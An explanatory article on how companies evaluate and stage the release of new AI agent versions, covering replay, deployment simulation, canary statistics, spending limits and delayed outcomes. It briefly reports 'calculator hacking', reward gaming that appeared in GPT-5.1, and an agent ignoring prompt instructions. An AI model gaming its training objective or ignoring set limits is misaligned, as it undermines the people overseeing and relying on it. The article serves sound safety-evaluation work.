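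Those conditions are hard to meet. The description of a situation must include everything that affects what happens next, the old policy must have reached every situation that the new one reaches, and the ratios must have an upper limit. The theory also assumes that the process keeps returning to earlier states, and an irreversible action, such as disclosing the factory's top price, prevents this almost by definition. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill give an example in which the first choice permanently commits the agent to one of two paths. Even when the frequencies are known exactly, each record yields an estimate of either zero or twice the true value. On some two-step problems, the repair gives noisier estimates than the plain product of ratios.

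Free text causes a more basic problem, because two purchasing agents that order the same bolts from the same supplier will almost never write the same email. A language model gives every possible email some probability, but the old version is so unlikely to write the new version's exact email that no realistic set of records will contain it. *The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) argues that importance weighting fails for such agents both because the product collapses over 50 steps and because the old model's records hardly cover the new model's actions. The probabilities are also often unavailable, because many companies use models through a service that doesn't disclose them.

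### Replaying old tasks with a new model

One shortcut is to run the new model on old tasks and feed it the recorded results. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a tool for such "mock replay", which gives the new model exactly the tool outputs that the old one received, without any live calls, and compares their conclusions. This makes sense as long as the new model makes the same tool calls as the old one. If it looks up a different supplier, the recorded output will still describe the original supplier.

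Gonuguntla measured how soon this happens when one model takes over from another. The agents fixed bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming tasks, using two Qwen3 models with 4 and 14 billion parameters. One model worked on a task until it finished or ran out of steps. Gonuguntla then rebuilt the project as it stood 30 and 70 percent of the way through, by rerunning the recorded commands in a fresh copy of the software environment, and let the other model continue from each point with the full history in view. A control run continued from the same point with the original model, to show how much would have changed anyway. The experiment had six rounds of 30 tasks each, with about 900 runs in total. The rebuilding worked, with every command returning the same status code as in the recording in 707 of 708 branches.

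| Switch | Point | Later actions rewritten (control) | Replayed states still valid (control) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small to large model | Early | 94% (67%) | 3% (27%) |
| Small to large model | Late | 75% (49%) | 34% (63%) |
| Large to small model | Early | 90% (23%) | 8% (74%) |
| Large to small model | Late | 61% (16%) | 39% (86%) |

The first percentage is an edit distance: the number of commands that must be changed, added or removed to turn one run into the other, divided by the length of the longer run. A replayed state counts as valid until the first command that differs. After an early switch, about three quarters of the runs differed from the recording at the first command, compared with 35 percent of the small model's controls and 6 percent of the large model's. Late switches caused less divergence, perhaps because more of the work was finished before the second model took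 over.

These figures would be misleading without the controls, because the small model departed from its own recording in 90 to 96 percent of control runs, even though Gonuguntla had set both models to always choose their most likely next word. Both measures also compare exact command strings, so listing the same files with a slightly different command counts as a departure. The figures therefore probably overstate how often a model changed its approach to the work.

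Switching also changed the result in five runs, from failed to solved or the reverse, while none of the 359 control runs changed. Gonuguntla also tested a common way of predicting the result of a switch from records, looking up how the second model did on the task alone. These predictions were right 97 to 100 percent of the time, but only because nearly every run failed. They missed all three successes after a switch and predicted two that never happened, so always predicting failure would have been more accurate.

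The experiment shows that a recorded path can stop being relevant within one or two actions, so a company that uses mock replay should record where the new model first departs from the path and discount everything after that point. It doesn't show that replay would rank two competent agents wrongly. It also provides little evidence on results, since the original runs solved only 0 to 3 percent of the tasks. Both models are small, come from one family and ran with tight limits on memory and steps. Much stronger agents might agree more often on the next step, or at least end up with equivalent repairs.

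Branching can replace replay only where somebody can rebuild the agent's surroundings. *ReplayRCA* (2026) uses a similar design to find which step caused an agent's failure. It restores the state before a step, substitutes another action and lets the agent continue, then compares the result with a run that repeats the agent's original action. The method requires a deterministic environment, and the program checks that every observation matches byte for byte, so it can work for a code repository but not for a negotiation with a supplier.

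### Asking only for the next response

The recorded situation stays valid if the new model answers only once. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at OpenAI in which researchers took real conversations up to a user's message, had the new model write the next reply, and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they counted the same kinds of misbehaviour in real use. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

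When the frequency of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 84 percent of the time. In cases where it could be compared with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, the simulation was right 92 percent of the time and the prompts 54 percent. The simulation was less good at estimating the actual rates. For GPT-5.4, its estimates were no better on average than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. Its largest error was for "calculator hacking", a form of gaming the training objective that first appeared with GPT-5.1. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction.

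Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as tools that behaved differently. This is a concern for agents, which depend on tools far more than chatbots do. The main study also left out OpenAI's coding agent and customers who build on OpenAI's models. But an audit of simulated replies would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, even though the behaviour was new. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the company now uses the method in its safety reviews.

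### Simulating the world, or simplifying the action

Estimating how a whole task would end requires some way to supply the replies that the records lack. In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) train a world model, a program that learns from old records to predict what an agent will observe after each action. The new agent then acts in this model one step at a time. They tested the method on text benchmarks such as shopping and question answering, where they could also run the agents for real.

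The simulated scores had an average rank correlation of 0.82 with the agents' real scores, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. Plain importance weighting averaged −0.61, which is worse than guessing. Its weights spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude.

But the ranking task was easy. Five of the six comparisons involved only five agents each, which were copies of one agent with 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of its actions replaced by random ones. A company choosing between two careful versions of a purchasing agent needs to detect much smaller differences. The uncertainty is also large with so few agents, and in the weakest case the 95 percent interval for the correlation ran from −0.91 to 1. And a correct ranking doesn't show whether the better agent is good enough to release.

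*OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) works without probabilities, starting from human ratings of an old model's answers and a set of unrated answers from the new one. Other language models rate both sets. The method then corrects their average rating of the new answers by the errors they made on the old ones, giving most weight to old answers that resemble the new ones in meaning. On two public data sets, it estimated how often people would prefer the new model's answer to a competitor's, with an average error between 0.01 and 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. The best rival method in each comparison was off by between 0.07 and 0.13.

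This still requires overlap, but in meaning rather than exact wording, and it assumes that answers with similar meanings attract similar rating errors. That assumption is risky for actions. Liu, Xiong and colleagues point out that two texts can differ by a single "not", look alike to a program that measures similarity of meaning, and lead to entirely different events. "Cancel the order" and "do not cancel the order" are such a pair. Xiang and colleagues tested only single answers and left longer interactions to future work.

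A third approach restores overlap by describing actions more coarsely. Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, reduced each reply of a health-coaching agent to which tool it used, if any, and whether it was brief or detailed. This gave eight possible actions, few enough for ordinary importance weighting. The logs didn't record the old agent's probability of choosing each action, so they had to estimate it. Their data came from seven students, who rated 280 replies.

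Always using a tool had the highest combined score, at 0.30 compared with 0.04 for never using one. Yet it appeared to harm users with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities, which the average did not show. Neither result is solid, because the four groups averaged fewer than two students each (seven in total), and because never using a tool did better on both parts of the score before Ozolcer and Bae weighted them. They also evaluated each reply separately and made no claim about long-term effects. The students' immediate ratings are at best a surrogate metric for their health.

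Simulated people can also stand in for real ones. Hut and Masoero (2026), in *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, tried this on 67 past marketing tests at a large online shop. For each test, a language model played 1,000 customers, each modelled on a real participant, and decided whether each would click on the old banner and on the new one. The simulation got the direction of the effect right in 70 percent of tests. Always predicting an improvement would have been right 57 percent of the time, and rerunning the real test would have reproduced the original direction only 69 percent of the time, because most of the effects were tiny. The simulation also leaned towards predicting improvements, so Hut and Masoero do not treat the 70 percent as clear evidence of skill.

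The sizes of the effects were badly wrong, because the simulated customers reacted much more strongly than real ones. Decisions on whether to launch a banner based on the simulation matched the historical decisions in 41 percent of cases, compared with 33 percent for guessing among the three options. Hut and Masoero corrected for the exaggeration by comparing simulated with real behaviour from before each test. This cut the squared error by a factor of about 77, but they report that gain for only 16 of the tests. If simulation is this inaccurate for banner clicks, where the company has 67 real results to check against, a simulated supplier in a month-long negotiation deserves little trust without a similar check.

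### Harms that the records never contained

Suppose the old purchasing agent never paid a deposit in advance, and the new version would pay one on one order in a thousand, each time losing $100,000 to a fraudulent supplier. The true average loss is $100 per order. Importance weighting estimates it at zero because the records contain no deposits to weight, and weighting by state frequencies does the same. The weights for one order would average 0.999 instead of 1, which is a warning sign in principle, but in a long task the gap would be too small to detect among the random variation.

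Coarse categories hide the deposit in a different way. If the category is "place an order", the estimate gives an order with a deposit the average result of orders without one. *OTROPE* would match the new order to the most similar recorded orders, although a language model rating it might give it a lower score because of the deposit. The learned world model of Liu, Xiong and colleagues is designed to keep its predictions close to the records, so its simulated suppliers would probably deliver the goods. A general-purpose language model playing the supplier could simulate a fraud, since its training data includes fraud from elsewhere, but the company's records would not show whether it does so too often or too rarely.

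A branch in a restored environment can reveal a new harm directly, if the harm happens inside that environment. If the new version deletes a database that the old one never touched, the company sees the loss in the copy while the original stays safe. For suppliers and customers, the company can at least find out what the agent would try to do. It can place the new version in each recorded situation, as Williams and colleagues did with conversations. It can then hold back the action and look up its class in a scheme like Waghmare and Sufi's. This can detect a proposed deposit or an attempt to disclose a price limit, but it doesn't estimate the loss, because no record shows what would follow. It also covers only situations that the old version reached. In Gonuguntla's experiment, more than nine in ten of the recorded states no longer applied after the early switches.

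## Widening release in stages when serious harm is rare

Records and simulations don't measure some harms, so the new purchasing agent eventually has to place real orders. As a precaution, companies usually let an agent place only a few at first. How much the company learns from this canary stage depends mainly on how common the feared failures are.

### Watching a canary continuously

*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes a Netflix method that works well when failures are frequent. Netflix runs each canary of its app as an A/B test, and engineers check the results repeatedly so that they can stop a bad version at once. But an ordinary significance test has its stated error rate only if they check once, because every further check adds another chance of a false alarm.

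Lindon and colleagues simulated two identical versions and tested for a difference after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 pairs. Two standard tests, each set to a 5 percent false alarm rate, raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of 100 runs, while the researchers' sequential test raised none.

The sequential test puts a margin of error around each group's measurements that is wide enough to hold at every sample size at once. After n observations the margin is

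ε = 0.85 × √((ln ln(e × n) + 0.8 × ln(1612/α)) / n)

where α is the error rate allowed for that group. The margin shrinks as data come in, and the test raises an alarm as soon as the two groups' bands stop overlapping somewhere. It compares whole distributions, so it can catch a version that makes the slowest videos start even later while the average stays the same. Engineers can also set a tolerance, and the test then passes a version once any remaining difference is almost certainly smaller than that.

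In one canary, a bug stopped videos from playing on several kinds of device, and the test detected it after 11 seconds. In another, videos took slightly longer to start, and the test detected the delay after 65 seconds. Netflix's earlier method would have taken at least 30 minutes.

This speed comes from the volume of data. Lindon and colleagues note that the test takes longer for a rarely used device, which produces few events. When applied to errors, the test compares the times between them, so its sample size is the number of errors, however many users there are. Suppose errors arrive at random and the new version doubles their rate. At a 1 percent false alarm rate, the formula requires about 400 errors from the old version and 800 from the new one. If the old version produces ten errors a second, collecting these takes 40 seconds. If the old version is a purchasing agent that places one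 disastrous order in 10,000, collecting its 400 errors takes about four million orders. A test built only for counting errors would need fewer errors, but still dozens.

### The rule of three

With disasters, a company hopes to see none at all, and it needs to know what a clean record proves. Suppose each order has the same chance p of ending in disaster, independently of the others. The chance that n orders are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

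(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, so p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p. At any higher p, a clean record would be even less likely. Statisticians call this bound the rule of three, and it is very accurate for long records. For example, a simulated release gate in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* made no harmful decision in 3,000 trials. The exact bound is 0.000998, and the rule gives 0.001.

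The table applies the rule to the purchasing agent, released at LinkedIn's old pace of six days per stage. It generously assumes that the company already knows how every order turned out.

| Share of orders | Orders so far | A clean record rules out rates above | Chance of any disaster so far, if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 60 | 1 in 20 | 0.6% |
| 10% | 180 | 1 in 60 | 1.8% |
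| 25% | 480 | 1 in 160 | 4.7% |
| 50% | 1,080 | 1 in 360 | 10% |

A canary release is therefore a good way to find an agent that ruins one order in 20, but an agent that ruins one in 10,000 will probably pass all four stages without incident. At full volume, it will then ruin an order every 50 days on average.

Showing that serious harm occurs in fewer than 1 in 10,000 orders takes 30,000 orders without any. That is 150 days at full volume, which is the exposure a staged rollout is meant to postpone. At 1 percent of volume, or two orders a day, it takes 41 years.

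Running the test is also dangerous. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the company should expect three disasters in 30,000 orders. An agent with a rate of 1 in 100,000, ten times safer than required, still has a 26 percent chance of failing the test by causing at least one disaster. A company that decides beforehand to tolerate one disaster needs about 47,400 orders. If it instead plans for 30,000 and extends the test only after a disaster, it gives the agent a second chance to pass, much like the engineers who keep checking. An agent with a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 then passes 7.6 percent of the time instead of 5.

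All these figures assume independent orders, but real orders come in clusters. Suppose the 30,000 orders go to 300 suppliers, and disasters are caused by dishonest suppliers. The number of trials is then closer to 300, and a clean record only rules out that more than one supplier in 100 is dishonest. *Evidence-Governed Adoption* similarly warns against treating several tasks from one user session as independent. It also says the agent must not change itself during the canary, because the company would then be watching a different agent from the one it approved. Strictly speaking, a model update on day 100 of the 150 restarts the count.

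One objection, made in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, is that developers take many precautions before release, so the useful question is how much a clean record adds to the confidence they already have. Suppose earlier tests leave a company 90 percent sure that its agent's disaster rate is 1 in 100,000, with a 10 percent chance that it is 1 in 1,000. After 3,000 clean orders, the probability of the higher rate drops to 0.6 percent. If the higher rate is instead 1 in 10,000, the same 3,000 orders only reduce its probability from 10 to 7.8 percent. Earlier evidence therefore makes it much quicker to dismiss a large hidden fault but hardly any quicker to dismiss a small one. Tests against simulated suppliers are also a weak basis for the initial 90 percent confidence.

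### Driverless cars

Self-driving cars are the best-documented attempt to gather this much exposure. Kalra and Paddock (2016) made the same calculation for them in the RAND report *Driving to Safety*. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars are no deadlier, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. If the cars' death rate equals the human rate, measuring it to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles and 96 deaths, or about 400 years of such driving. Google's test fleet had covered only about 1.3 million miles by 2015. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone could not prove the cars safe before they were released to the public. Injuries are about 70 times more common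 than deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do.

By June 2026, Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's self-driving car project, had driven about 271 million miles with no one at the wheel, according to its figures for five metropolitan areas. It carried passengers in a few cities and added others over the years, so the release itself supplied the miles that a test fleet could not. Waymo's analysis found that its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance (841 fewer), and 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse (55 fewer). The second result implies about three such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58, a gap far too large to be chance.

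The independent Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a smaller but still large advantage. It compared about 50 million driverless miles with human driving and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for the driverless cars and 4.06 for human drivers, as reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. The evidence on deaths is thinner. Waymo's total is close to 275 million miles, but that benchmark assumes no deaths, and measuring the death rate to within 20 percent would take more than 30 times as many miles.

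A good average can also hide poor results in part of the data. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the same study found Waymo's cars crashed more often than human drivers in Austin. In an earlier edition of Waymo's safety figures, the human benchmarks cover surface streets and exclude freeways.

Waymo had opened freeways separately, in only five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways after three of them drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 and a separate incident involved highway patrol vehicles. The department called the recurring incursions an imminent hazard because they had continued after an earlier restriction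 and after fixes that followed similar incidents in May (Technopolis News, *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide*, 2026). Waymo then voluntarily paused freeway rides in its other markets.

Millions of miles on city streets could not have shown how the cars would behave at a freeway construction site. But because Waymo had treated freeways as a separate stage, it could withdraw from them and keep serving the cities. The regulator also acted before the incidents had caused any collisions or injuries, according to Waymo (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Near misses are more common than injuries, so they reveal a fault sooner. A company with an AI purchasing agent could likewise count the bad orders that a reviewer stopped.

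The comparison with driving has limits. Kalra and Paddock could look up how often human drivers kill and injure people, but few companies know how often their human buyers place a disastrous order. Also, a car can harm only the people near it, while a software agent can affect anything its credentials let it access.

### Why a small share doesn't cap the damage

LinkedIn's risk formula multiplies by the share of users who receive a change because, on a website, cutting that share from 100 percent to 1 percent cuts total harm a hundredfold.

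Giving the purchasing agent a smaller share of orders makes disasters less frequent but no less severe. At a rate of one disaster per 10,000 orders, the chance of a disaster on any given day falls from 2 percent at full volume to 0.02 percent at two orders a day. But if the agent orders 100,000 motors when the factory needed 100, the bill is the same in the canary stage as at full release. If it deletes the shared list of suppliers, the old version and everyone whose orders it was handling lose the list too.

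The number of users or tasks is the wrong unit for measuring a release stage, because one task may give the agent access to the company's whole credit line and can contain many actions. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* points out that a minor error early in a sequence can cascade into high-impact actions. For example, an agent that mistakes a stock count in boxes for a count of single parts may place 40 wrong orders before the task ends. The survey also lists verifying rare events as an open problem for agents.

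Average scores make rare, serious harm even harder to detect. Suppose the new version places 1,000 orders, of which 999 score 1 and one bankrupts the factory and scores 0. Its average of 0.999 beats the 0.99 of an old version that makes harmless mistakes in 1 percent of its orders. *Evidence-Governed Adoption* recommends taking rare catastrophes out of the average and giving them their own hard limits or maximum rates. A hard limit can work from the first order, but checking a maximum rate still takes as many orders as the rule of three requires.

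### When both versions deal with the same suppliers

If the old and new versions of a purchasing agent run in the same factory, they share suppliers, stock and software. The new version can therefore change conditions for the orders that the old version handles, which are the control group, much as the ride-hailing policy did for its own control group. This interference can make a benefit look larger than it is or hide a harm.

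Suppose a steel supplier can deliver 100 tonnes a week and each version tries to order 70. The new version replies faster and gets 70, which leaves 30 for the old one. In the comparison, the new version gets more than twice as much steel, but if the company releases the new version fully, the factory will still get 100 tonnes.

Suppose the new version tells the supplier the most the factory would pay, and the supplier raises its prices by 5 percent for both versions. Both groups then pay the same prices, so comparing them shows no harm and the release widens. Comparing prices before and after the release might reveal the increase, but such comparisons at Microsoft could not reliably detect a change as small as 5 percent. Shared software can hide harm in the same way. If the new version sends so many queries that the stock database slows down, the old version starts missing deadlines too.

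The first of two partial fixes is a switchback design, in which the whole factory uses one version at a time and the version for each period is chosen at random. The two versions then never compete for the same steel in the same week. But effects can carry over from one period to the next. A supplier who learned the top price in March still knows it in April, when the old version is back. Experimenters normally discard the data from just after each switch and wait for such effects to fade, but the effects of an irreversible action may never fade.

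Switchbacks also take a long time. If each period lasts a month, each version gets only six a year. By the sample-size formula given earlier for A/B tests, six periods per version are enough to detect only a difference of at least about 1.6 standard deviations (4/√6). If the factory's monthly costs have a standard deviation of 5 percent, the difference would have to be about 8 percent. The new version also handles every order during its periods, so the company gives up the small first stage.

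In a cluster design, the company divides its orders into groups that rarely affect one another and assigns each whole group to one version. Bolts, paint and packaging might have separate suppliers, for example. The new version can start with one small category, so the design works with a canary. The drawback is a smaller sample. With 20 categories, the company has ten independent cases per version, even if each category contains thousands of orders. If a disaster tends to affect a whole category at once, ten categories without one rule out only disaster rates above about 1 in 4 categories.

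The boundaries between clusters are also hard to maintain. All the categories draw on the same cash and warehouse space, and an agent free to look for new suppliers may find one that sells both bolts and paint. A designer has to draw the boundaries before knowing whom an open-world agent will choose to deal with during the test.

Both designs make the comparison between versions fairer. Neither provides more chances to observe a disaster that happens once in 10,000 orders.

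### Limiting what the canary may do

If limiting an agent to a small share of traffic doesn't cap the damage, the company can also restrict the agent's powers. *Evidence-Governed Adoption* proposes limiting a canary by share of requests, set of users, the kinds of tools the agent may use, the number of tool calls, the data it may read, its running time and its total budget. Where an agent can change records or start processes outside its own system, the paper suggests two stricter modes. In shadow mode, the agent works on real cases but its actions have no effect. In approval mode, a person has to confirm its actions.

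The company sets these limits before it evaluates the new version, according to what has changed. Rewording a prompt is a low-impact change, changing how tasks are routed is medium-impact, and adding access to payments or sensitive data is high-impact. The impact level determines how widely and how long the canary runs, who must approve it and who may roll it back. Someone also needs explicit authority to stop the canary under conditions that the company wrote down in advance.

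Suppose the purchasing agent's first 60 orders may go only to approved suppliers, with no deposits and at most $500 per order. The agent can then spend no more than $30,000 on those orders, whatever its disaster rate. The company can know this without seeing 30,000 clean orders, as long as the ordering system enforces the limits. An instruction in the prompt isn't enough, because the agent may ignore it.

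A spending limit doesn't prevent harms that involve little or no spending. A $500 order for the wrong part could stop a production line. An email that reveals the factory's top price is free to send, so the company would also have to keep that price out of the data the agent can read.

Restrictions also reduce what the company learns. If the canary forbids deposits, even 30,000 clean orders are no evidence about how the agent handles deposits, just as Waymo's miles on city streets were poor evidence about freeways. When the company later allows deposits, it starts a new canary and counts clean trials from zero. In the meantime, it can learn something by recording how often the agent tries to pay a deposit and is blocked.

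Nobody has yet tested this proposal on a real agent. The experiments in *Evidence-Governed Adoption* simulate only the statistical check that comes before the canary. In each of 3,000 simulated campaigns, the check judged ten proposed updates, some of them harmful. When the automatic grader overrated every update by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, an uncorrected check accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 campaigns. A check that first measured the grader's error on a separate sample and corrected for it accepted no harmful updates. But in a further simulation, where every proposed update was harmful and the separate sample was unrepresentative, the corrected check failed in all 3,000 campaigns. The paper outlines a study with a real agent, including a canary with fixed limits on exposure and tools, and describes that study as still necessary.

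## Judging an agent whose results arrive late

The company finds out how each order turned out 30 days after the agent places it, whereas the canary calculations assumed that every outcome was already known. The agent keeps ordering in the meantime, and the company has to decide whether to widen the release while most of the outcomes are still unknown.

### Counting unresolved actions

If an agent acts at a steady rate, its unresolved actions are the ones it took within the last outcome delay:

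unresolved actions = actions per day × outcome delay in days

At full volume, the purchasing agent places 200 orders a day and each result takes 30 days, so 6,000 orders are outstanding at once. If 1 percent of them are bad, the agent has already done harm 60 times when the first result arrives. If results took ten minutes instead, an agent that orders around the clock would have only one or two orders outstanding (200 × 10/1,440). Giving the new version only 5 percent of orders reduces the outstanding orders to 300 and the bad ones to three, but the company then gets only ten results a day to learn from.

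When delays vary, the formula uses the mean delay. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) proves that a learner that acts once per time step has, on average, no more results outstanding than the mean delay in time steps. An action taken s steps ago is still unresolved if its delay is longer than s, and the probabilities of this, summed over all s, equal the mean delay. A few very slow results can therefore add a lot to the number outstanding. Suppose 99 percent of orders resolve in 30 days and 1 percent end in a two-year legal dispute. The mean delay is then 37 days, and the agent has 7,400 unresolved orders, of which about 1,460, or a fifth, are disputes.

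The number of outstanding results does not measure how much is at stake. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, reports that Cursor's autocomplete handles over 400 million requests a day, or about 4,600 a second. If programmers take about a second to accept or reject a suggestion, the autocomplete has nearly as many results outstanding as the purchasing agent. But a suggestion changes nothing until somebody accepts it, whereas 6,000 binding orders at $500 each commit the factory to $3 million.

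### Late sales and ad fatigue

Advertisers have dealt with late results for years. A click comes within seconds of an ad, but a sale can follow up to a month later. *Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling* (2022) reports that in a 2020 data set from the advertising company Criteo, about 59 percent of conversions came on the first day and the rest were spread over the following weeks. A company that waits 30 days for complete data bases its predictions on last month's customers. If it instead counts everyone who hasn't bought yet as a lost sale, it underrates its ads.

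Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, found a way between the two. The method estimates both the probability p that a user will ever buy and how long buyers usually take. If delays follow an exponential curve with a mean of m days, the probability that someone who hasn't bought after t days will still do so is

p × e^(−t/m) / (1 − p + p × e^(−t/m))

Suppose p is 10 percent and m is five days. After one day without a sale, the probability of an eventual sale is still 8.3 percent, so it is too early to tell. After 15 days it is 0.6 percent, and the model can safely treat the user as someone who won't buy.

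The same correction could help with the purchasing agent. Its failures often arrive late, so a naive count is too optimistic, rather than too pessimistic as it is for ads, whose successes arrive late. Suppose 1 percent of orders lead to a complaint from the factory floor, after 30 days on average and with the same exponential pattern. After the agent's first 30 days and 6,000 orders, the company would have heard about 22 of the 60 bad ones, and the apparent failure rate would be 0.37 percent. To correct this, the company has to know how late complaints usually come. An ad company can learn the pattern from its past sales, but a new version of the agent that makes a new kind of mistake has no such history.

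Some effects of advertising take months to appear. People who see many poor ads learn to ignore ads, which Google's researchers call ads blindness. An ordinary A/B test can't isolate this learning, because the immediate effect of showing more ads is much larger and changes with the season. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, solved the problem with a second test group. The same browsers stay in the first group and see the new ads for months. The second group also sees the new ads, but Google picks a new set of browsers for it each day from those that normally see the old ads. Both groups see the same thing on any given day, so a difference in how often they click comes from what the first group has learned.

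The researchers followed ten changes to the ad system in this way. After each change, users' willingness to click moved gradually to a new level, roughly along an exponential curve. Each study usually took about three months, so even Google had few to learn from. Based on these results, Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, whereas short tests alone could have supported showing more ads. Google says the cut was good for both users and its business.

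This design works because one day of different ads hardly changes anyone and Google has a huge pool of fresh browsers. A factory has perhaps a few hundred suppliers, and a supplier that has learned the factory's top price can't be used as a fresh case again.

At the music service Pandora, the effect took even longer to develop. Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, analysed an experiment with almost 35 million listeners that ran for 21 months from June 2014. Nine groups, each with 1 percent of listeners, got different amounts of advertising, and a control group of 10 percent got the usual amount. The group with the most ads heard 84 percent more per hour than the group with the fewest. Listening declined gradually, and the effect levelled off only after 12 to 15 months. In the final month, each extra ad per hour reduced listening time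 by about 2.1 percent. A test of a month or two would have found only about a third of the long-run effect.

Pandora's delay was much longer than the purchasing agent's, so delay alone doesn't distinguish agents from advertising. The difference is how much a company commits while it waits, which is a matter of degree. Pandora risked a small part of its audience, a few listening hours at a time, and could go back to fewer ads at any time.

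### Predicting slow results from quick ones

A company that can't wait can try to predict the slow outcome from quick measurements. The best-known method is the surrogate index, which the economists Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang proposed in a 2019 working paper and published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2026. It has two steps:

index(S, X) = average outcome of past cases with quick measurements S and background X

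estimated effect = average index under the new policy − average index under the old policy

Suppose S is whether a supplier confirms an order within a day. In the company's records, 98 percent of promptly confirmed orders turned out well, compared with 90 percent of the others. The old version gets prompt confirmation for 70 percent of its orders and the new version for 90 percent. The average index is therefore 95.6 percent for the old version and 97.2 percent for the new one, so the company can wait one day instead of 30 to predict an improvement of 1.6 percentage points.

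The prediction is correct under three assumptions, which *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out:

- **Unconfoundedness.** Nothing else distinguishes the cases that each policy handles. The company can ensure this by assigning orders to the two versions at random.
- **Surrogacy.** Once the company knows S and X, knowing which version placed the order adds nothing to the prediction. This fails if the new version gets quick confirmations by accepting a cheaper grade of steel.
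- **Comparability.** The quick measurements predict the outcome as well now as they did in the past records. This fails if suppliers have since begun to confirm every order automatically.

Surrogacy can fail even if the new version has no side effects, because the quick measurement and the slow outcome may share a hidden cause. Well-run suppliers confirm promptly and ship good parts. If the new version only keeps reminding badly run suppliers until they confirm, their parts stay as bad as before, but the index still includes the full eight-point difference for each of those orders. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that such confounding leads to overestimates. Confounding can even produce the "surrogate paradox", in which a change raises short-term engagement but fewer people stay in the long run.

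Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested this method in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, the Netflix review that the platform experts cited. They used the first 14 days of data to predict the 63-day effect of each of 1,098 variants of Netflix's personalisation algorithms, then compared the predictions with the measured effects. The statistical conclusions agreed about 95 percent of the time.

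The 95 percent figure makes the method look better than it is. About 79 percent of the two-month effects were not statistically significant, so a rule that always predicted "no detectable effect" would have been right that often. The figure is probably a little high as well, because the index found no significant effect for about 86.5 percent of variants, which implies disagreement on at least 7.5 percent. The launch decisions are more informative. Of the variants that the index would have launched, 79 percent were also significantly better after two months, and none were significantly harmful. The index missed 35 percent of the variants that should have been launched.

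Zhang and colleagues think two-week tests are worthwhile even though they miss some improvements. Netflix would need to run about 53 percent more tests to make up for the missed improvements, and the shorter length leaves room for many more than that. The argument holds when the main harm from an error is a missed improvement.

The purchasing agent is harder to judge early because an order for steel has no partial result after 14 days. Netflix's outcome was a daily measurement averaged over 63 days, so after 14 days the company already had 22 percent of it. Sigerson and colleagues report that an early reading of the same metric is generally hard to beat but can do badly for rare, one-off events and for new or radically changed products. They also point out that companies stop obviously harmful experiments early. The long experiments available for checking a surrogate therefore include few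 very harmful changes, so the surrogate is least tested on the releases a company most wants to catch.

### When the surrogate improves and the outcome gets worse

The best-known failure of a surrogate comes from medicine. A heart attack can damage the heart's electrical system and cause extra heartbeats, which can turn into a fatal loss of rhythm. Doctors therefore expected drugs that suppressed the extra beats to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which started in 1987, tested this on heart attack survivors with at least six extra beats an hour.

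Doctors gave 755 patients either encainide or flecainide and 743 a placebo. They stopped this part of the trial after ten months on average because patients on the drugs were dying at 2.5 times the rate of those on placebo (95 percent interval 1.6 to 4.5), and deaths from disturbed heart rhythm were 3.6 times as common (*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*). The drugs did suppress the extra heartbeats, according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*. Rhythm disturbances and blocked blood flow were about as common in both groups, but were more often fatal in patients on the drugs. A follow-up trial of a third drug also ended early, in 1992, after more deaths.

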